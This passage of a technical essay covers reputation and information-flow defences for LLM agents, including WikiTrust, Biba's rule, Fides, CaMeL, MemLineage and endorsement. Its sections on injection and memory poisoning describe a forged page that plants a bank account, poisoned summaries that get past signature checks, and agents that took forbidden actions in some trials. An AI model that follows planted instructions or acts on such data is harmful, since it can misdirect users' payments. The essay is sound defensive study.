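Colouring individual words can expose very small changes. Adler and colleagues show an article in which someone changed the Danish prime minister's name from Fogh to Fjogh, which contains the Danish word for a fool. Readers could easily miss the extra letter, but the new word stood out in orange. If agent C had changed Kestrel's price from 4.80 to 8.40 directly in a well-reviewed table, D would have seen one orange price among white ones.

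### Vandals and self-promoters

WikiTrust stores deleted text along with its trust. Otherwise, restored text would count as new, and a vandal could destroy the trust of every word on a page by blanking it. Each deletion multiplies the stored trust by 2<sup>−r</sup>, where r is the deleting editor's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. A deletion by the most reputable editor halves the trust, and one by an editor of reputation zero leaves it unchanged. When someone restores the text, it returns with its stored trust, except at the edges.

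Raising trust unfairly is a more serious attack. An editor could insert a false statement and then make many small edits elsewhere on the page, each of which would count as another approval of the statement. To prevent this, Adler and colleagues store with each word a list of the last three editors who raised its trust. An editor on the list cannot raise the word's trust again until three others have done so. They also increase c<sub>r</sub> to 0.3 in this version, because blocking some increases lowers trust overall.

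Extra accounts help an attacker only if their reputation is higher than the word's current trust, and reputation takes work to earn. The tests could not show how well this defense holds against a determined attacker, because they used old edits by people who did not know that anyone would score their work.

### What the scores predict

Adler and colleagues tested text trust on 1,000 randomly chosen articles from the English Wikipedia, each with at least 200 revisions. Only 3.4% of the text scored in the lower half of the trust scale, but it accounted for 66% of the text that editors deleted from one version to the next. This low-trust text had a 33% chance of being deleted in the next version, compared with 1.9% for text in general. For text in the lowest fifth of the scale, the chance was 62%. Deletions by vandals, which are harder to predict, count for little in these figures.

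Reputation contributed a good deal to this result. When Adler and colleagues gave every editor the maximum reputation, so that trust depended only on how many revisions a word had survived, the precision at a trust of 4 out of 9 fell from 33% to 17.5%. The model of attention in the fourth step made no appreciable difference. They suspect that people mostly edit passages that have changed recently anyway, so few low-trust words remain elsewhere.

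Even the full system tests only whether text is stable, and stable text can be false. Adler and colleagues decided against measuring truth because they considered it poorly defined for many articles and expensive to assess. A plausible error that no editor checks will gain trust with every revision. A correct statement on a controversial subject may stay orange for years because editors keep replacing it.

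The reputation study did compare survival with human judgement. Seven volunteers rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. For edits that others quickly undid, the ratings depended heavily on who had made them:

| Author of the quickly undone edit | Judged bad | Judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Low reputation | 66% | 19% |
| Higher reputation | 16% | 68% |

So most of the undone edits by established authors were good. Adler and de Alfaro explain that editors regularly replace text about current events, remove notices about needed work once someone has done it, and move passages to other articles. The software counts all of these as deletions. The ratings are few and the volunteers often disagreed, but the gap is large. A reversal is much better evidence of a bad edit when the author already has a poor record.

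Low reputation alone is a weaker warning sign. On the French Wikipedia, excluding anonymous authors, 23.9% of edits by low-reputation authors were short-lived, compared with 5.7% of all edits. About three-quarters of the low-reputation authors' edits still lasted, many of them presumably made by capable newcomers.

Qin and Cunningham (2012), in *Assessing the Quality of Wikipedia Pages Using Edit Longevity and Contributor Centrality*, used the same measure to judge whole articles. They scored 9,290 history articles by how much of their authors' work survived, and compared the ranking with the quality grades that Wikipedia's editors assign. Their results suggest that the score improves when it also reflects how central the authors are in Wikipedia's networks of discussion and co-authorship. However, the ranking became poor when they replaced the amount of surviving work with each author's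 percentage share of the article. Good articles attract more editing, so the score may partly measure how much attention an article gets.

WikiTrust's developers coloured the whole English Wikipedia as of February 2007 for a public demonstration and later offered a Firefox plug-in. The project seemed inactive by 2012, and its server was offline by September 2017, although the code remains available.

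### Survival of code written by agents

Nobody appears to have run WikiTrust's algorithm on text that AI agents edit, but researchers have measured how long agents' code survives. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects, from the day a project accepted each line until someone changed it or 2025 ended. The lines came from 2,794 pull requests (proposed sets of changes), about half made by agents and half by people.

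If every pull request counts equally, developers modified agents' lines at 0.83 times the rate they modified people's lines in the same project. If every line counts equally, the difference is not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues show why the choice matters with an invented project of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% when counted by line but 1% when counted by pull request.

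A change to a line did not always mean the line was bad. Only 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code fixed bugs, while 38.3% improved or extended it. The figures for people's code were similar, at 32.5% and 35.4%. A reputation system that counted every change against the author would penalize agents for writing code that others wanted to build on.

Crediting the right author is another problem. The researchers inspected 325 pull requests that the dataset attributes to agents. Agents made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, agents and people both contributed to 21.8%, and people did all the substantive work in 6.2%. Authorship of the rest was unclear.

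In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) varied nine such choices on a larger set of lines. For Devin, an agent marketed as fully autonomous, the result depended on these choices. Across projects, developers modified Devin's code sooner than human-written code in 15 of 22 analyses when the researchers treated all lines as independent, but in only three after they accounted for one commit often changing many lines in the same project. For agents that work under closer supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choices changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

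Similar survival rates can also hide a difference in quality. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Xia and Miller, who found that developers replaced agents' code at about the same rate as people's but fixed bugs in it about 1.5 times as often. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the result on bug fixes depended on how they classified the reasons for changes. They recommend classifying these reasons with language models rather than keyword rules, because the models' labels agreed with human labels about as well as two people's labels agree with each other.

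A developer who wants to score agents by survival should therefore record why each change happened. Bug fixes could lower an agent's reputation, while extensions would leave it unchanged or raise it.

### Proposals for reputation among agents

Most current proposals score agents by ratings or task results instead of by whether their edits survive. In *DRF* (2025), agents rate each other's contributions to a task, and ratings from agents with better reputations count for more. This makes unfair ratings possible, a problem WikiTrust avoids. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) limits the effect of unfair ratings by having every agent keep its own table of reputations. Reports from others can adjust an agent's entries but cannot outweigh what it has observed itself. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes fining agents that report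 dishonestly and excluding them from future groups.

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, comes closer to Wikipedia, with a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together. An agent's own record consists of two numbers that both start at 1. The first, α, grows when others accept its contribution or when its vote matches the final decision. The second, β, grows when others reject its contribution, when its vote goes against the final decision or when it receives a sanction. Its local reputation is

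r = α / (α + β)

After nine good outcomes and one bad one, the score is 10/12, or 0.83. A newcomer starts at 0.5, which is high by WikiTrust's standards, but the protocol gives newcomers only the minimum voting weight until they have built up a record.

Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation of 100 agents. Under moderate adversity, 82.6% of the items the protocol accepted were good, compared with 79.1% for a simple majority vote. Under stress, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Weighting votes by reputation accounted for 3.2 points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under stress. The simulated agents followed seven fixed patterns of behaviour, so the results do not show how real language models would vote.

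Both the rule for votes and WikiTrust lower an agent's reputation when it correctly objects to a popular error, because it disagrees with the result. This weakness does little harm on average if the majority is usually right, but a receiving agent most needs the dissenter's objection when the majority is wrong.

Reputation also works differently as an incentive for agents than for people. Adler and de Alfaro preferred their system to a simple count of edits largely because a count would encourage people to make pointless edits. Their system predicted short-lived edits only slightly better than the count did, with a precision of 23.9% against 21.6% on the French Wikipedia. Many agents keep no memory from one task to the next, so, as Johnson points out, an agent may not know that anyone has punished it. The software therefore has to enforce a penalty by restricting what the agent may do. The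 company that runs the agent can still respond to a falling score by changing the prompt or the model.

A single score may also hide large differences between tasks. In the DELEGATE-52 tests, most models kept Python code nearly intact but damaged documents in other fields. *DART* (2026) therefore stores a profile of each agent's skills alongside its long-term reputation. Splitting the record this way leaves less evidence for each skill, so a new agent will take longer to earn a reliable score.

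### Copying text without reviewing it

WikiTrust's third step assumes that an editor who leaves a sentence alone has read it and found it acceptable. This is doubtful for people and even more so for agents. A script that changes one cell in a table leaves the others in place without any model reading them. A model that rewrites the whole table may reproduce a wrong price simply because it was in the input.

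Suppose C has a reputation of 0.8 and gives the wrong price for Kestrel, "8.40", in its summary. Three more agents, each with a reputation of 0.9, then correct the spelling, shorten a sentence and adjust the layout. None of them opens B's price table. The trust score for "8.40" rises from 0.416 to 0.65, although D has no more reason to believe it than before. Zeng planted a wrong name in a briefing and most chains passed it on unchanged, which suggests that this scenario is realistic.

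How much survival should count depends on the chance that the reviser would have caught an error. If a price has a probability p of being wrong, and a reviser catches a wrong price with probability s and never rejects a correct one, the probability that a surviving price is wrong is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1, a reviser that catches nothing leaves the probability of an error at 10%. One that catches half of all errors lowers it to 5.3%, and one that catches nine in ten lowers it to 1.1%. Developers can estimate s, the share of errors a reviser catches, by planting errors and counting how many it finds.

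Software can log exactly which text was in a model's context and which sources the model opened, whereas WikiTrust had to infer what an editor had read from the position of the edit. A trust system for agents could therefore raise the trust score of a price only if the log shows that the reviser had both the price and its source. Requiring a recorded comparison of the two would be better, because a model may have both figures in its context and still miss a difference between them.

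### Rewritten passages

WikiTrust tracks words from one version to the next by matching sequences of text. This works well on Wikipedia, where people mostly change small parts of a mature article. Language models often rewrite a whole passage, leaving few long sequences that match. WikiTrust would then treat most of the passage as new text and discard the trust it had gained from earlier reviewers.

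This is partly right, because a model that rewrites a passage can change any fact in it, so the old approvals may no longer apply. But if every word in C's summary is new, every word gets the same shade of orange. The altered price no longer stands out, and D would know only that the whole summary needs checking.

The half point for replaced words does not solve this. It protects the reputation of the earlier author, who still gets a quality of +0.5 when someone replaces a paragraph completely, but the trust of the words themselves is lost.

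Developers could instead attach trust to facts. A program could extract each supplier and price from the table and the summary, match them by supplier, and carry the trust over only where the price is the same. The eleven correct prices would keep their trust and Kestrel's would lose it. This works for prices, dates and names, but it is much harder for an argument or a qualified judgement, because a model would have to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it could make mistakes. Where possible, it is simpler to have agents submit small edits and leave the rest of the file untouched, as people do on Wikipedia.

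### Reviewers that share a model

The list of recent editors counts each account separately, so three agents running the same model appear as three reviewers, even though they will tend to overlook the same errors. Johnson describes their judgements as correlated draws from one distribution, which violates the assumption of independence behind the usual arguments for trusting a majority.

By the formula above, if three independent reviewers each catch half of all errors, the probability that a surviving price is wrong falls from 10% to 1.4%. If they all have exactly the same blind spots, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed, and the probability falls only to 5.3%. Real agents presumably fall in between, because random variation, different prompts and different tools make even copies of one model behave differently.

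A system could respond by listing the model behind each editor and allowing only one increase per model. This rule is crude because models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages, and two agents on one model may have checked different sources. Whether editors used independent evidence matters at least as much as whether they run on independent models. An agent that opens Kestrel's current page adds new evidence even if it runs the same model as C.

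Reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's answers, so in Johnson's protocol they submit sealed votes and reveal them only after voting closes. Sealed voting had the largest effect of any part the simulation tested, adding 8.2 to 8.6 points of precision. It prevents reviewers from copying each other, but not from making the same mistake independently. Johnson hopes that open participation will attract a mix of models, but doesn't solve the problem of ensuring it does.

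### Short histories and new model versions

The articles in WikiTrust's test had at least 200 revisions each, but C's summary has one author and no reviser before D has to act on it. Its text trust therefore comes almost entirely from C's reputation. Such a score still has some use. Adler and de Alfaro consider reputation most valuable for fresh text, which no one else has examined, and an agent that handles hundreds of orders a day can build a long record quickly.

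But that record may belong to a different system. The company can replace the model behind C overnight and keep the same name, account and signing key, so D would see a reputation that the old model earned. A new model is often better on average, but it may be worse at the task at hand. Changing the prompt or tools can have a similar effect.

Some systems let old results fade. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a moving average:

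new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × latest performance

If λ = 0.9 and C's performance drops from 0.9 to 0.5 when the model changes, C's reputation is still 0.64 after ten more tasks. With a smaller λ, the score adjusts faster but also drops sharply after a single unlucky result.

Johnson shrinks both α and β while an agent is inactive. At the rate used in the simulation, an agent's α of 90 and β of 10 fall to about 33 and 3.7 after 100 inactive rounds. Its reputation is still 0.9, but new results will change it more because it is based on less evidence. This helps when an agent returns after a long absence, but not when its model changes between two orders on the same afternoon.

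A more direct solution is to give each combination of model version, prompt and tools its own reputation. Every update would then create a newcomer. Newcomers to Wikipedia have to start with a reputation near zero because nobody can test them first, but a company can test a new version on last month's orders, for which it already knows the right prices, before letting it handle live ones.

The new version could also inherit a small part of the old record. If it starts with α = 9 and β = 1, its reputation is 0.9, the same as its predecessor's. Ten failures in a row would lower that reputation to 0.45, but only to 0.82 if the new version had inherited the full record of α = 90 and β = 10.

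## Carrying distrust from a source to what is made from it

An agent with an excellent reputation can still pass on a bad source. Suppose one of the pages agent A saves is a forgery that lists a new bank account for payments to Kestrel. B copies the account number into its table, and C includes it in the summary. Neither makes a copying error, so D can't detect the problem from their reputations. C signs the summary, and D's signature check passes.

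The check passes because C wrote the summary. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that once a receiving agent adds an authenticated message to its context or memory, the message's origin may no longer be visible.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) reproduced this with a scripted agent that worked in two sessions. In the first, the agent read a document from an outside vendor and stored a summary of it under the user's key. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email because of it. Software that checked only signatures had no record of the vendor's document, so it treated the summary as trusted and allowed the email.

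Distrust of a source therefore has to extend to whatever agents make from it, but it is hard to stop that distrust from spreading to everything else.

### Biba's low-water mark

The oldest strict rule for this dates from 1977. Kenneth Biba, who was studying how to protect military computers from sabotage, gave every program and every file an integrity level. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program's level drops to that of the least trustworthy file it has read:

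i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

Here s is the program, o is the file it reads, i is the level before reading and i′ the level after. The program may then change only files at or below its own level.

After a program reads a file, its level is no higher than the file's, and anything it writes to has a level no higher than its own. When information passes through a chain of programs, the last file therefore can't have a higher level than the first.

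In the valve order, the user's instructions are at level 3, signed quotations from suppliers are at level 2, and public web pages are at level 1. The ordering system is at level 2, and all four agents start at level 3.

| Agent | Reads | Level afterwards | May write |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kestrel's web page (1) | 1 | Saved pages at level 1 |
| B | Saved pages (1) and one signed quotation (2) | 1 | A table at level 1 |
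| C | The table (1) | 1 | A summary at level 1 |
| D | The summary (1) | 1 | Nothing in the ordering system |

A single web page is enough to stop the purchase. D can't order from Kestrel, and it can't order from the supplier with the signed quotation either, because that price reached D through the same table.

Biba himself saw that a program could lock itself out of files it needed just by reading something, and that the only remedy was to restart it. He also considered letting the program write anyway and lowering the level of the file it changed. D's order would then go through, but it would lower the ordering system to level 1, and the next agent to read from that system would drop to level 1 too. Biba objected that this version reveals improper changes but doesn't prevent them. A stricter version forbids programs to read anything below their own level, which would leave D with no web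 prices.

### Labels that the model cannot change

Current defences for agents use the same principle under the name of information-flow control. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across several requests, credits the principle to Biba. Most of these defences have only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. Many also have confidentiality labels, which restrict who may see the data.

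Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes ordinary software that labels each piece of data as it comes in, copies the labels to whatever the agent makes from that data, and checks them before each tool call. The software keeps the labels outside the model, so text on a web page can't change its own label even if it deceives the model.

The second step is the hard one because nobody can separate the sources a model needed from those it merely read, so its output has to take the labels of them all. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this "label explosion", in which every item eventually has every label and the labels no longer distinguish them. With two labels, everything becomes untrusted, as in the table above.

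One way around this is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed pairing a privileged model, which can use tools but never receives untrusted data, with a quarantined model, which reads untrusted data but can't use tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names CaMeL and Fides as systems that implement this pattern.

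CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, belongs to a group of defences that *Agent libOS* (2026) describes as isolating the plan or taking the order of steps from trusted input. Text that the agent reads later can't redirect the agent. But a safe plan can still use bad data. If the plan is to pay Kestrel, the forged page could supply the account number. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL checks such data flows only if someone gives it policies to enforce.

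*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system developed at Microsoft that hides data from the planning model only when reading it would change the label of the model's context. Software stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. D could archive all the supplier pages this way.

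Buying from the cheapest supplier is different because the right action depends on what the pages contain. In Fides, the planning model can query a quarantined model about hidden text, and software can restrict the answer to a fixed format. D might ask which of twelve approved suppliers is cheapest and accept only one of those twelve names as an answer. A forged page could still make D choose the wrong approved supplier, but it could not put a new bank account in the answer.

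Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as paying bills while attackers hide instructions in the data. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every such attack. With the policies turned off, practical attacks succeeded against all the planners, including Fides, so hiding data was not enough without the check before each tool call.

The policies also stop some legitimate work, and Fides recovers part of it. With the policies on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. With the policies off, its extra steps reduced usefulness by 6.3%. These figures don't measure the total loss of usefulness from the policies, which would require comparing Fides with the policies on to a basic planner with them off. Wang and colleagues list Fides as an unrefereed preprint, whereas CaMeL has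 been peer reviewed.

Zhong, Chen and Wang tried to narrow the labels instead of hiding the data. Their system, RTBAS, estimates which parts of the context a tool call depends on, either by asking another model or by measuring attention, the internal weights a model gives to earlier text. They report that it prevented all targeted attacks on AgentDojo and lost 2% of its usefulness under attack. This doesn't show that RTBAS loses less usefulness than Fides, because the two percentages have different baselines.

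Labels can also name their sources. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, an agent that reads an untrusted website gets that site's name in its label. If it then tries to write somewhere that requires the user's level of integrity, it causes an error, though it may still call other tools that its label permits. For D, a name would be more useful than the word "untrusted", but a summary of twelve suppliers' pages would still have all twelve names in its label.

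Microsoft and GitHub have added experimental labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and to the server through which agents use GitHub. The server labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This rule is simple to apply, but it depends on where a file is stored, so if an agent saved a summary of a public page in a private repository, a later agent could receive it as trusted.

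### What MemLineage stores with a memory

Ouyang and Hou built MemLineage for summaries that outlast the session in which an agent wrote them. They point out that Fides discards its labels at the end of a run, so a stored summary would come back without one. MemLineage puts the label in the memory entry and signs the two together. If C's summary went into such a memory, its entry would contain these main fields:

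| Field | Value for C's summary |
|---|---|
| Identifier, time and random number | Unique to this entry |
| Content | The paragraph of prices |
| Writer | Agent C |
| Source hash | Digest of the original data |
| Context hash | Digest of the prompt that C received |
| Trust level | 3 |
| Parents | The user's request and the price table |
| Weights | One number from 0 to 1 for each parent |
| Signature | C's, covering all the other fields |

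The parents are derivation links, and the weights estimate how strongly each parent influenced the new entry. The trust levels run in the opposite direction from Biba's, with 0 for trusted entries, 1 for entries derived from trusted ones, 2 for entries derived from untrusted ones and 3 for external material. Since the signature covers the level, nobody can lower it later without C's key. The software also records every entry in a Merkle log and checks the signature and the log before an agent sees a retrieved entry.

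### Which links pass the label on

A new entry takes the worst level among the parents that influenced it strongly enough:

L(c) = the largest L(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new entry, w(p, c) is the weight of the link from p to c, and τ is a threshold that the developer sets.

Suppose C writes its summary from the user's request, which has level 0 and a link weight of 0.8, and the price table, which has level 3 and a link weight of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.30, both links count and the summary gets level 3. With a threshold of 0.50, only the user's request counts and the summary gets level 0. A higher threshold therefore lets more untrusted material through, because fewer links count.

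The rule compares each link's weight with the threshold separately and never multiplies the weights. If every link has a weight of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.30, the label passes through any number of steps unchanged. Ouyang and Hou prove that an entry stays untrusted if at least one path leads to it from an untrusted source and every link on that path is above the threshold. The proof goes link by link along the path, since each link above the threshold makes the child at least as untrusted as its parent.

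The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the weights are. If no link is above the threshold, MemLineage trusts the new entry by default, so an entry can be approved for lack of evidence. Ouyang and Hou accept this to avoid false alarms, and they note that a developer can reverse the default.

### Three ways to estimate influence

MemLineage can get its weights in three ways:

| Method | Weight of a link | Requirement | Main weakness |
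|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 if the source was in the model's context, otherwise 0 | A log of what the model read | Labels entries that owe nothing to the source |
| Model judge | Another model's score for how much the source influenced the entry | One more model call for each write | The judge can be wrong, or the source can manipulate it |
| Attention | Total attention from the new entry to the source | Access to the model's internal values | Most commercial models don't provide this access |

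The uniform method misses nothing that the software logged, and any threshold below 1 gives the same result. It is close to Biba's rule, so it also spreads labels too widely. The other two methods are meant to limit this spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests a more general version, in which graded labels measure how much information an output carries about each source.

A judge has to read untrusted text to score it, so instructions in the text could influence the judge. To make this kind of attack harder, Ouyang and Hou pass the text as quoted data, tell the judge to treat it only as data, and limit it to 20 sources of up to 2,000 characters each. They acknowledge that some risk remains. The limits may also leave out the part of a long document that mattered.

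Ouyang and Hou describe attention as the strongest of the three methods but report no measurements of it, and their judge was a script that returned fixed scores. Zhong and colleagues tested a model judge and attention on AgentDojo, but without summaries that pass from one session to the next. Nobody seems to have measured how often either method loses a label over a chain of summaries.

### How a label fades over five summaries

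Ouyang and Hou did work out what would happen if the judge grew less confident with every summary. In their steepest example, the weight of the link at step K is

w<sub>K</sub> = 0.9 × 0.7<sup>K−1</sup>

The first summary's link to the untrusted source has a weight of 0.9, the second summary's link to the first has a weight of 0.63, and so on. A lost label stays lost, so the label survives to step K only if w<sub>K</sub>, the smallest weight so far, is above the threshold.

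| Step | Weight | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 0.63 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 0.44 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| 4 | 0.31 | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| 5 | 0.22 | Lost | Lost | Kept |

A developer who tests a threshold of 0.30 on one summary will see the distrust label remain easily, and it also remains through the next three steps. At the fifth step, the weight is about 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the summary becomes trusted.

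For chains of up to five steps, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10. This was the highest value that worked in their tests, although the formula would allow anything below about 0.216. Even 0.10 can be too high for longer chains, because the weight falls to 0.07 at the eighth step.

The pattern of decay is an assumption, and it may be wrong. The judge compares each summary only with the one before it, so its confidence may not fall as the chain grows. A real judge might instead give steady scores, or unpredictably drop one link at the second step. Still, the example shows why a developer has to test a threshold on chains as long as those the system will produce.

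### The check before a payment

MemLineage lets agents read untrusted memories and use them to answer questions. But when an agent tries to take a sensitive action, such as making a payment, sending an email or running code, an action gate checks the labels of the retrieved entries that the action's details draw on. The software attaches these labels, so the gate doesn't rely on the model to identify its sources.

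The gate also limits which sources may supply each detail. For example, the recipient of a payment might have to come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user. D could then pay Kestrel even while the forged page is still in its context, if the account number came from Kestrel's real bill.

If a detail comes from the wrong source, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user, substitute a trusted value if it has one, or remove the untrusted text and have the model try again. Ouyang and Hou compared this detail-by-detail check with a broader gate that refuses any sensitive action once untrusted text is in the context. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted material, the broader gate completed none of the legitimate actions. Checking each detail blocked the attacker's value in all 13 cases and completed nine of the legitimate actions.

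### What the tests establish

The main test used three scripted attacks on an agent's memory:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone plants entries with an unregistered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Bad entries arrive by a permitted route, under the agent's own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises bad material and stores the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

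Signatures alone fail in two of the three cases because the agent's own key is valid. In this test, MemLineage used the uniform method, so it did not depend on a judge's scores.

Each result comes from a script that fixes what both the attacker and the agent do. Ouyang and Hou chose this design to separate the effect of the defence from that of the model's own caution. They ran the test 1,000 times with identical results, which confirms that the software behaves consistently but adds no evidence about attackers who adapt or models that behave unpredictably.

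They also connected MemLineage's gate to six banking cases from AgentDojo, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent. Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded in only one case. They then made the agent vulnerable by having it treat records in tool outputs as trusted instructions, and adapted the attack to match. This attack succeeded in all six cases, both with no defence and with signatures alone, and in none with MemLineage.

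Blocking the attack did not complete the user's task. Under the vulnerable profile, the agent finished two of six tasks both with no defence and when the gate only refused. Replacing the attacker's details with trusted ones raised this to four. But the trusted details came from the benchmark's correct answers, which stood in for sources such as a bank's invoice records. A company would first have to connect those records and decide which to trust. AgentDojo also has no memory that lasts across sessions, so the banking cases tested the gate but not whether labels carry through stored summaries.

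Ouyang and Hou tested that part with live models, repeating the two-session task from the start of this section, in which the agent summarises a vendor's document and later acts on the summary. With no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model took it in any trial, but the samples are small, and the 95% intervals extend to true rates of 16% and 28% respectively.

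The defence adds little delay. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took 0.7. These times don't include a model judge, which would add a model call to every write.

### When the host leaves out a parent

MemLineage assumes that the host (the computer and software that run the agent) is honest and that nobody has stolen its keys or tampered with the model. This may be reasonable for one company's own memory, but it is a stronger assumption in the valve order if different companies run C and D. If C's host fails to list the price table as a parent of the summary, the summary has no link to any untrusted source. C signs it, and D receives it as trusted.

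Such an omission can happen even when the host is honest. MemLineage automatically treats recently retrieved entries as parents, but it can miss a parent if the agent writes without a retrieval just before. In a scripted test of this case, the forbidden action went through. It also went through when the untrusted source had a weight of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30.

A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that depend on an entry with no recorded parents, and another counts every recorded link with a weight above zero. Together they blocked both cases. But the first setting also blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which a user had stored a direct request to send an email. The request had no parents because the user wrote it, so the user would have to confirm it again or attach a trusted source.

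### Lifting a label after a check

If labels only spread, agents eventually have little data left that they can act on, so somebody must be able to remove a label after checking the data. Security researchers call this endorsement, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

Suppose a buyer calls Kestrel and confirms the price of 4.80. The buyer can endorse that price for this order, but the bank account in the same summary should stay untrusted. Endorsing the whole paragraph would mark both as trusted.

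Endorsement also doesn't correct errors. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and information flow, endorsing a value changes only its label. If the buyer endorsed 8.40 without checking it, D would have a wrong price with a trusted label.

C should not be able to endorse its own summary just because it finds the contents convincing. In the LLMbda calculus, the result of an endorsement stays untrusted if untrusted data caused the program to reach that endorsement. For example, if C's software endorses the new account number because of a claim on the forged page that Kestrel has verified the account, the number keeps its untrusted label. The decision to endorse has to come from something the page can't influence, such as the user's instruction or a fixed procedure.

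A model can help with the check without being able to approve an action on its own. *Agent libOS* lets classifiers block an action or pass it to someone else, but not approve it. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model point out relevant evidence, but releases an action only when several conditions all hold, and the model's explanation alone can't authorise it. A manipulated model could still delay D's payment by raising a false alarm, but it could not approve a payment to the forged account by itself.

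*Agent libOS* also makes each approval to release confidential data valid only once, for one actor, one destination, the exact content and particular versions of the sources. Similar limits would suit endorsements. The buyer's approval of 4.80 would then apply to the saved copy of Kestrel's page and lapse if A fetched a newer version.

A person can decide when no fixed rule applies, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval lead to confirmation fatigue. Microsoft therefore recommends asking only when an action would break a policy, and showing the user where the untrusted data came from. For D's payment, a useful request would show the new account number, the page it came from and the account on Kestrel's last bill.

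Sometimes it is easier to remake the item without the suspect source. *Agent libOS* describes an approach that identifies which inputs matter and has the model regenerate its output from those alone. The new output then needs only the labels of those inputs. In the valve order, rerunning C without the forged page would not be enough, because B has already copied the account number into the table. The derivation links show that B's step has to be rerun first.

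## Matching reliance to the evidence and the action

Agent D can learn from a label or a trust score how doubtful an item is, but not what to do with it. D can use the summary of valve prices as it stands, check it against the price table or Kestrel's page, ask the buyer, have C redo it, or refuse to place the order. The best choice depends on how likely the summary is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do in D's next action. A price reliable enough for a rough budget may be too uncertain for a payment.

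### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an item has a probability p of being wrong, acting on a wrong item costs L, and a check costs c. If the check finds every error, D should check when

p × L > c

If an error would cost 10,000 and has a 5% chance of occurring, the expected loss is 500, ten times the 50 that a check costs. The check breaks even when the chance of an error equals the cost of the check (c) divided by the loss (L), here 0.5%. D only needs to know that the chance is above 0.5%, not whether it is 5% or 15%, so a crude estimate is often enough.

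Real checks miss some errors. A check that catches a share s of errors saves s × p × L. If it catches 60%, it saves 300 for a cost of 50 and leaves an expected loss of 200. D should skip the check only if it catches fewer than 10%.

The other responses fit into the same comparison. Suppose the check catches 80% of errors, while asking the buyer costs 150 and catches all of them. Redoing the work costs 200 and leaves a 1% chance of error, and D has the work redone whenever it learns of an error. Refusing the order forgoes a profit of 1,000. With p still at 5%, the expected costs are:

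| Response | Loss of 500 | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 25 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Check | 63 | 162 | 266 |
| Ask the buyer | 160 | 165 | 170 |
| Redo | 205 | 300 | 400 |
| Refuse | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The item and its history are the same in all three columns, but the cheapest response changes from using the item to checking it to asking the buyer. Refusing becomes the cheapest if the loss is 200,000 and no buyer is available, because either checking the item or redoing the work would still leave an expected loss of about 2,000.

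D should make this comparison for each detail of an action. A wrong price for Kestrel costs 400, while a wrong bank account could cost the whole payment of 4,800, so D should check the account number even when an error there is much less likely. A check is also worthless if no result could change what D does. If Kestrel can't deliver in time, D has no reason to verify its price.

### A trust score from six factors

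The rule requires a probability of error, which a provenance record doesn't contain. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for agents that stores every item in a graph, along with the agents, sources and actions connected to it. The system computes a substitute for this probability from an item's recorded ancestors.

Before ranking items, the software removes any that the requesting agent isn't permitted to read, however relevant or well sourced they are. An agent may read an item only if it has access to all of the item's recorded inputs. If no agent has that access, only the agent that wrote the item may read it.

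The software then ranks the remaining items by relevance to the query multiplied by path trust, and returns the top five. Path trust is a product of six factors, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

ρ = S × I × F × P × V × A

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| S, source trust | The lowest trust label among the source ancestors, or 0.80 if the record lists no source |
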